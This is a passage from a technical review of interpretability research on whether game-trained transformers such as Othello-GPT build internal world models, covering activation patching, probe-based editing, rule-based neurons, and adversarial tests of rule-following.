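Researchers can avoid some unrealistic activation values by copying activations from a run on a real input. They run the network on two inputs, copy activations from the second run into the first at a chosen layer, and let the first run continue. If its output changes to match the second input, the copied activations carry a difference that the later layers use. If the output doesn't change, the later layers may not use those activations, or they may get the same information from elsewhere, such as the activations for earlier moves.

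Davis and colleagues added the activations from six tokens later in the game to the current ones, instead of replacing the current ones as a proper swap would. Afterwards the network put only 55% of its probability on moves legal on the current board and 62% on moves legal on the later one. Each move in their notation normally takes two tokens, so the edit mixed boards three moves apart, with different players to move. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether swapping works.

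Copying a whole layer shows that something in it matters, but not which variable. To test one variable, researchers copy only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction *d*, of length 1:

*x*′ = *x*₁ + (*d* · *x*₂ − *d* · *x*₁)*d*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the activations for the two inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can create an illusion. The output can behave as if the variable had changed although the network doesn't normally use the information in that direction. The swap works through what they call a dormant parallel pathway.

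Suppose one activation, *a*, follows the variable, but no later layer uses it. Another activation, *b*, affects the output but is 0 for all ordinary inputs. The two inputs have the activations (*a*, *b*) = (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Swapping either activation alone doesn't change the output, because *a* is unused and *b* is 0 for both inputs. But if *d* points diagonally between the *a* and *b* axes, the formula gives (0, 1). This swap makes *b* nonzero, which neither input does, and the output may change just as if the network had been using *a*.

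Makelov and colleagues conclude that the method needs additional evidence that the network uses the chosen direction, but they don't reject it. Showing that part of the direction has no effect on the output wouldn't be enough to discredit a result, since that is probably true of most directions in a large network. The problem in the example is that *b* never varies on ordinary inputs, yet the swap gives it a value neither input had.

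This illusion is a particular danger when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most. A probe is less likely to put weight on *b*, because *b* doesn't help it predict anything. But Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that a probe's directions may not match those the network uses for its own predictions. Their alternative adjusts the activations until the network itself favors the desired output, and they report that it was more reliable than earlier methods on two language benchmarks.

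Without a probe, though, it is harder to tell which variable the edit has changed. In Othello, such an edit could make C4 a likely move without changing the network's representation of any disc.

### A readable board that can't be edited

Brodjian and colleagues compared decoding and editing directly by training the same eight-layer network on different environments. Four were versions of Othello. Two of these let players place a disc next to any of their own, so a move no longer had to trap anything. One of the two kept the flipping of trapped discs and the other dropped it. Another version kept the usual placement rule but dropped flipping. The rest of the environments were versions of Rayworld, a simple world of moving discs.

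They measured how well probes could read the state with a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a guess that ignores the network. For editing, they compared the network's new prediction with the correct answers for the edited and unedited states, looking only at the parts of the output that should change:

Edit Index = (*d*_old − *d*_new) / (*d*_old + *d*_new)

Here *d*_new is the distance from the prediction to the correct answer for the edited state, and *d*_old is its distance to the correct answer for the original state. The index is +1 if the prediction fully matches the edited state and −1 if it still matches the original. An edit counted as a success if the index was at least +0.4 and the error over the whole output fell by at least a quarter.

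There were three kinds of edit. The linear edit made the smallest change that would make a linear probe predict the new state. The gradient edit used a nonlinear probe and changed several layers, as the original Othello edits did. The third edit used an inverse map, a small network trained to predict the activations from the state, and replaced one layer's activations with its output. The table gives the linear probes' scores on the input and on the network's activations, followed by the Edit Index for each method over 1,000 tests.

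| Environment | Probe on input | Probe on network | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, usual rules | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, new placement, flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, new placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, usual placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
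| Rayworld, 128 rays, exact positions | 0.31 | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays, exact positions | 0.33 | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays, appearance | 0.48 | 0.94 | +0.38 | +0.46 | +0.87 |

Under Othello's usual rules, all three methods worked about equally well whether or not a real game could reach the edited board. But editing worked least well in the two versions of Othello whose boards the probes could read most accurately.

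With the usual placement rule and no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes scored 1.00 even on an untrained network. The trained network never has to represent colour separately from the square, and nothing in its training shows which moves would be legal if a disc had the other colour. Probes can decode the colours, but the network evidently doesn't use them as a separate variable.

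In the version with new placement and no flips, the legal moves do depend on which discs belong to whom. The network predicted those moves almost perfectly, so it must use disc ownership in some form. Yet both edits based on probes failed. An inverse map trained only on positions after 20 moves succeeded at that point in the game, with an index of +0.86, although no game could reach the edited boards. The same kind of map failed one move later, when it was the other player's turn. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a variable.

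One possible explanation is that discs never change colour in this version, so the network can look up the move that placed a disc instead of storing the whole board in the latest move's activations. Editing only those activations would miss much of what the network reads. When Brodjian and colleagues also edited the activations for the move that had placed the disc, the index for an inverse map trained on the whole game rose from −0.03 to +0.40, which is consistent with this explanation.

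The best layer for reading the board also wasn't the best for editing it. With the usual rules, the nonlinear probe's score rose from 0.966 after the fifth layer to 0.976 after the eighth, but the inverse map's index fell from +0.81 to +0.16. Brodjian and colleagues then stopped the last two layers from reading the activations for earlier moves, and the network's loss rose by only 0.013, from about 2.03. Blocking this in every layer from the fifth on raised the loss by more than 0.25. So the network seems to finish gathering information about the board from earlier moves around the fifth layer and then work out the legal moves from it. This helps explain why late edits also failed for Hazineh and colleagues and for Karvonen.

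### Positions and appearances in Rayworld

In Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed in front of an observer, who sees each frame only as a row of brightness values, one per ray. A nearer disc covers more rays, but the frame doesn't show its distance directly. The network learns to predict the next frame, and an edit moves one disc to a new place.

Probes could read the discs' positions and speeds well from the network, but editing along the same directions didn't work. The linear edit could make the probe's output match the new position exactly while the predicted frame stayed almost the same. Brodjian and colleagues then swapped in activations from a run in which the disc had been in the new place, which gave an index of at least +0.86 from the fourth layer on. The activations therefore contained what the network needed to draw the disc there, but the probe's directions didn't control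 where the network drew it.

The network may never compute positions in two dimensions. It may instead shift the recent frames and gradually draw the next one. Passing the activations from each layer straight to the output step produced a rough version of the next frame after the third layer. A probe could recover the position from this rough frame even if the network never computed it.

Edits worked better when the labels described a disc's appearance (which rays it covers) rather than its exact position. With 8 rays, the gradient edit's index rose from −0.07 for exact positions to +0.46. Even labels from an evenly spaced grid over the scene raised it to between +0.35 and +0.39. The grid was easier to edit than exact positions although nonlinear probes read it less accurately, scoring at most 0.54 compared with 0.93.

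The training task may explain why the network doesn't need positions. To predict well, it has to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different predictions. Similarly, a reward-trained agent needs to distinguish two states only if they differ in present or future reward. If the observer is fixed, a network needs to represent only what that observer will see. Brodjian and colleagues therefore trained another network on frames from changing viewpoints. Its activations were computed before it received the next viewpoint, so they had to support predictions from any viewpoint it might receive.

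With 8 rays, the index for exact positions rose to +0.55 for the linear edit and +0.42 for the gradient edit. When the network could reread the earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint, the indices fell to −0.79 and −0.61. The gain was much smaller with 128 rays, where neither method passed the threshold for success. All these networks shared one architecture, and the tests covered only the next prediction. In standard Rayworld, the effect of a successful edit mostly disappeared one frame later because the network reread the old frames.

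## Whether a readable board amounts to a world model

Researchers who agree that Othello-GPT has a readable board still disagree about whether it has a world model, partly because they define the term differently. Some use it to mean an internal record of the current state. Others also require the network to follow the rules in every position, or to rely on the state when it learns a new task. Othello-GPT meets the first requirement much better than the other two.

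### What different authors demand

The most explicit definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* All three also worked on the original Othello-GPT study. They split a network at some layer, so that

*f*(*x*) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))

where *f*₁ turns the input *x* into activations and *f*₂ turns the activations into the output. Let *m* be a simplified description of the world behind the input, such as the board behind a list of moves. The activations contain a world model if a simple function *g* recovers that description, at least approximately:

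*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) = *m*

Researchers have to decide beforehand which functions count as simple, and the usual choice is a linear probe.

A result like this can be trivial, so the definition adds further conditions. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function recovers *m* from the input. For example, a linear function can roughly recover some geography from counts of which words occur together, so a map inside a language model may have come straight from its data. A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function recovers *m* from the output. A network trained to judge whether reviews are positive has to represent that judgement, so finding it inside the network would not be interesting.

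The last condition concerns use. A world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines all of it, which means that some function φ satisfies

φ(*m*) = *f*(*x*)

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games meets most of these conditions. Linear probes with relative labels recover the board much better from its activations than from the list of moves. The model outputs 60 move probabilities, and many different boards allow the same moves, so even a perfect output wouldn't reveal the board. Editing the board encoded in the activations changes the predicted moves. Most of the dispute is about whether the board determines the output completely.

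Li and colleagues deliberately leave out two things that other authors require of a world model: knowledge of what actions do, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by the term, and good behaviour. A program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues don't think it helps to call that a model of the game. Researchers who test behaviour have the opposite concern, that a network may contain a readable board and still break the rules.

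| Demand | Test | Can probes settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The activations reveal the board | Probe new games | Yes |
| Training made the board readable | Probe the input and an untrained network too | Yes |
| The output doesn't reveal the board | Probe the move probabilities | Yes |
| The board affects the output | Edit the board in the activations | No |
| The board alone determines the output | Compare move lists that lead to the same board | No |
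| The network never breaks the rules | Search for games that lead it to an illegal move | No |
| The network learns new tasks in terms of the board | Train it further on labels that depend on the board | No |
| The network knows the effects of actions | Examine its choices between many goals | No |

### A board built from local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues made an influential case against a unified world model in a 2024 online post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found that many of the network's neurons (units in the hidden part of a layer) follow narrow rules about particular squares. For example, neuron 421 in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

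Suppose B4 and C4 are white, D4 is black, and Black plays A4. The move flips B4 and C4, so A4, B4 and C4 are now all black. White moves next, so black discs are "theirs", and the rule gives the right answer without using the colour of any disc. Nor does it require checking whether D4 is occupied, because the central squares hold discs from the start.

The rule can also be wrong. Suppose B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all white and F4 is empty. Black can still play A4 if A3 is white and A2 is black, because the move traps A3. Nothing in row 4 changes colour, but the neuron marks three white discs as black. The rest of the network has to outweigh this neuron to get the board right. The readable board would then be the sum of many such contributions, and no single part of the network would apply the flipping rule in general.

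*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this search to whole layers. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each tree could use up to four yes-or-no conditions in a row. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an *R*² above 0.7. When the researchers replaced the well-predicted neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead sharply reduced its performance.

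They also tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where only that pattern was present (targets) with positions where only the other was (controls). For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the target positions and 0.8% of the control positions. But in about two-thirds of the target positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must help to predict the same moves.

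Many of these neurons are compatible with a world model because their rules refer to the board. Othello's rule for legal moves is itself a list of local patterns. A1, for example, is legal if it is empty and, in at least one of three directions, a run of one to six opposing discs is followed by one of the player's own. That makes 18 patterns for A1 and 960 for all 60 playable squares. One neuron can detect one pattern, so a single layer of 2,048 has enough neurons for the complete rule. A neuron that checks one diagonal may be handling one case of that rule.

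The neuron for A4 is different because its rule is only approximate. This neuron helps work out the board, which requires the network to reconstruct a long series of flips. The case against a unified world model is therefore stronger for the early layers than for the layers that turn the board into legal moves. But local rules don't fully explain even the early layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites work by Maar that found circuits that carry colour changes from one move to the next, which the decision trees can't capture.

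### Two routes to the same board

If a network's predictions depend only on the board, they should be the same for every sequence of moves that reaches that board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They used the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. To apply this to a network, they counted a move as accepted if the network gave it a probability above a small threshold.

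Their compression measure uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. In Othello, the openings D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 both leave White's discs on C3 and E5 and Black's on D3, C4, D4, E4 and D5. The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both openings. It fails if it accepts a continuation after only one of them, because the board is the same.

Their distinction measure uses pairs of move sequences that lead to different states. The two openings compared earlier, D3, C3, F5, E3 and D3, E3, F5, C3, produce boards that differ only on D4, and Black can play C4 only after the first. A network that distinguishes the boards correctly should accept C4 after the first opening and reject it after the second. Recall is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the network finds, and precision is the share of the distinctions it makes that are correct.

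Both measures are necessary, because a network that accepted every move in every position would score perfectly on compression but would never distinguish one board from another.

The Othello network trained on random games did much better than the championship network, whose board is also harder for probes to read. The championship network's failures on compression show that its board is not causally complete, because if φ(*m*) = *f*(*x*) held, two sequences with the same *m* would produce the same output. The board could still affect the output alongside other information, such as a familiar order of moves.

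The threshold is a weakness because a small change in probability can turn an accepted move into a rejected one. Balogh and Jelasity criticise it as arbitrary. The threshold matters most for a network trained on expert games, which may give a legal but bad move a very low probability because experts rarely play it.

### Learning a new task from the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network handles a new task. They compare this with Newton's laws, which predicted orbits and also applied to other problems. If a network has learned the state of a game, it should generalise from a few new examples based on that state.

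The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. They did this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time, and compared its answers on other sequences. Two measures summarise the results:

R-IB = the probability of the same answer, given the same board

D-IB = 1 − the probability of the same answer, given different boards

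IB stands for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another, R for respecting the state, and D for distinguishing it. Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For Othello, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all contained the same moves in different orders and led to the same final board. Otherwise, a network could have scored well just by checking whether two sequences contained the same moves.

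The table compares networks trained on Othello with networks that started the new task from random weights. The transformer is the same type of network as Othello-GPT, and the other four process a sequence by updating an internal memory.

| Network | R-IB, random start | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, random start | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
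| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello made four of the five networks more consistent across move sequences that lead to the same board, but it didn't help the transformer. It also made all five worse at telling different boards apart. Even so, each trained network's most probable next move was legal at least 99.2% of the time.

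Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. To check, they split pairs of different boards by whether they had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the other pairs, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. As in Rayworld, the training objective doesn't require the network to distinguish boards within these groups. However, boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which could explain part of the difference.

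Random labels also lower D-IB for a network that represents the board square by square, even if its activations record every disc correctly. Two boards that differ in one disc should have similar activations, and a network with little further training will tend to produce the same output for both. This similarity doesn't explain why the transformer's R-IB was only 0.703, because if its activations depended only on the board, its outputs for sequences with the same board would always match.

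But in the same study, training on Othello helped all five types of network learn three other tasks about the board. The first was to predict which colour had more discs, and the second was to predict whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time on the first task and 96.5% on the second, compared with 75.4% and 85.5% for one that started from random weights. On the third, a similar task about the discs on the edges, the trained transformer scored 99.6% and the other 96.7%. Counting discs by colour requires information about the whole board, so the networks evidently learned something from Othello that they could reuse.

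Vafa and colleagues' results show that networks with better inductive-bias scores did worse on these tasks, although the paper concludes the opposite. The paper summarises each network's scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reports correlations without their signs, giving 0.96 for accuracy on the edge task. Recalculating this correlation from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. Much of the negative correlation comes from the RNN that started from random weights, whose ratio of about 23 is far above the rest. The correlation doesn't show that the random-label test predicts how well a network can reuse the board.

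### Searching for games that break a network

A network can do well on ordinary games and fail on unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity call a chess network "sound" if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that doesn't end the game. One failure shows that a network is unsound, so they let an opponent search for failures. In their strongest test, the opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

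None of their 24 networks was sound. One of them, trained on 10 million random games, chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games, but the strongest opponent still made it fail in 97.2% of games. In 44.5% the failure was an illegal move, and in 50.2% the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. The published breakdown doesn't explain the remaining failures. The network also failed in 26.3% of games when it played both sides after the opening.

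The network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess seemed more robust in games that began with openings from its training data, where the same opponent defeated it less than 40% of the time. The figure was 66.7% after 20 random moves and 86.4% after 60. The network follows the rules well in positions like those that people reach, but less well elsewhere. This fits what Li and colleagues call a "local" world model, which holds only for some states of the world.

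Many of the networks also broke down abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. If a network relied only on the board, the length of the game wouldn't matter. But this failure may have a technical cause. Balogh and Jelasity's main networks use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate list of numbers for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the lists for later places. Networks with the LLaMA design could still predict some legal moves beyond 150 moves.

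The probe results looked much better. For the network trained on 10 million random games, a probe on the last layer classified 95.5% of squares correctly. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a version of the network to predict the board along with the next move. The probe for this version was almost perfect on ordinary games, but the strongest opponent still made the network fail in 97.6% of games. Making the board readable in the last layer did not help the network follow the rules.

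Their evidence that the networks don't use this board is less clear than it first seems. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that tried to mislead the probe succeeded less often than random play, but both success rates include wrong predictions that the game was over. If only illegal moves are counted, this opponent succeeded more often, at 13.4% compared with 9.3% for random play. The same was true for 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games, though in one case the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. The comparison is tentative because the breakdown accounts for well under half of the failures against random play.

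Moving a piece from an empty square suggests that the network has the wrong board. But the most common errors included moving pieces that couldn't legally move, for instance because they were blocked or the player had to answer a check. A network with an accurate board could still make these mistakes if it applied the rules badly.

### Evidence from other networks and other rules

The case for a world model would be weak if it depended on one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 random games, error rates for the models that hadn't been pretrained on text ranged from 35.6% to 73.6%.

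Pretraining on text usually made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from. Whatever they learned about the board therefore came mainly from the games.

Because probes can pick up accidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard instead looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. In one version, they fitted the map to pairs of activations from the same positions in 1,000 games. The other version used no matched pairs and inferred the correspondence from the overall arrangement of the activations. They report accuracies of up to 99% without matched pairs and high similarity between the models, and consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

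But the comparison used the models' final layers, which directly produce the move predictions. Models that predict the same legal moves could have similar final activations even if they worked out those moves in different ways. The comparison therefore shows that the models learned something in common, but not that it was the board. Comparing middle layers would be more informative, because edits there have the largest effect on the predictions.

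The study also contains evidence against the models. After training on all the random games, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard connect this to planning and strategy, but the moves only had to be legal. A model that tracked the board reliably should continue from its own legal move about as well as from one in a test game.

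Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules instead of the network. Ordinary Othello flips every disc in a trapped line, but the NoMidFlip variant flips only the two at the ends. DelFlank has a different starting position, lets players place a disc next to any of their own, and removes trapped discs from the board. A third variant, Iago, is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

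The researchers trained eight-layer networks on equal numbers of games from two variants. The networks predicted legal moves in both games almost perfectly, and linear probes could read the board in both. For Othello and NoMidFlip, the probes' weights pointed in nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, but it exceeded 0.90 in most layers after the researchers rotated one set of weights to fit the other. Fitting a rotation to random weights gave only about 0.68, so the fitting alone does not explain the higher similarity.

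Chawla and colleagues then edited the board of one game with probes trained on the other. These edits worked almost as well as those made with probes trained on the same game. The network therefore seems to store the discs in the same format for both games, although the games have different rules for changing the discs.

The probe weights for Othello and Iago were no more similar than random ones, but a rotation raised their similarity to 0.98. The researchers also fitted one rotation to the activations from all layers. When they applied it at any layer except the last during an ordinary Othello game, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The representation therefore doesn't depend on which symbol stands for which square.

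This is good evidence for a shared record of the board, which is what Chawla and colleagues mean by "world model". It is weaker evidence about the rules. Iago has the same rules as Othello, and DelFlank shares Othello's three labels for each square, so a common format is useful in both cases. A network could store two games in the same format and still update the board by local shortcuts. The edits also changed all eight layers at once, so they don't show where in the network each game uses the common board.

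Some move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The best prediction after such a sequence combines the legal moves of both games, weighted by how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues report that a small part of the middle layers identifies the game, and that changing the activity there changes which rules the network applies. When the two games differ sharply, the network settles on one early instead of continuing to allow for both.

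### A used board that fails in rare positions

Most of these findings can be true of the same network. Edits show that the board affects the output, and failures show that it doesn't determine the output perfectly. Li and colleagues accept that a network can use a world model together with unrelated shortcuts, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour, and they cite Othello-GPT as an example.

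The tests also measure different things. The editing experiments report average errors, which can be low even if the network fails on a small group of boards. A hostile opponent looks for those boards, so its success rate doesn't show how often the network fails in ordinary play.

Such boards might remain after training because mishandling a pattern that matters in only one position in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the average loss. A network built from local rules can therefore learn the common patterns well and the rare ones badly. In Othello, a move that traps six discs in a row is one case of the general rule, but a network that learns each pattern separately needs to see enough examples of it.

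The two sides still disagree about whether the network would correctly handle a pattern it had never seen. It should if it learned the general rule, but not if it has a separate neuron for each pattern. Researchers could test this by training a network on games that include moves trapping six discs along three edges of the board but never along the fourth. The original study held out some opening moves, but that doesn't settle the question because the remaining games still contained most of the same local patterns.

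When a network makes an illegal move, it may have represented the board incorrectly or misapplied the rules to a correct board. Balogh and Jelasity's chess results suggest that misapplied rules are often the problem. When the opponent that targeted the probe led the network trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 14.4% of the time. In the other cases, the last layer contained enough information to rule the move out, but the network still made it.

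The same check in Othello should use the middle layers, where edits are most effective. If the board represented there is wrong, the error comes from the rules that build it, such as the one for A4; otherwise, it comes from the later layers that compute legal moves. Late positions are the best place to start, since Cao and colleagues found that illegal moves become more probable as the game goes on.
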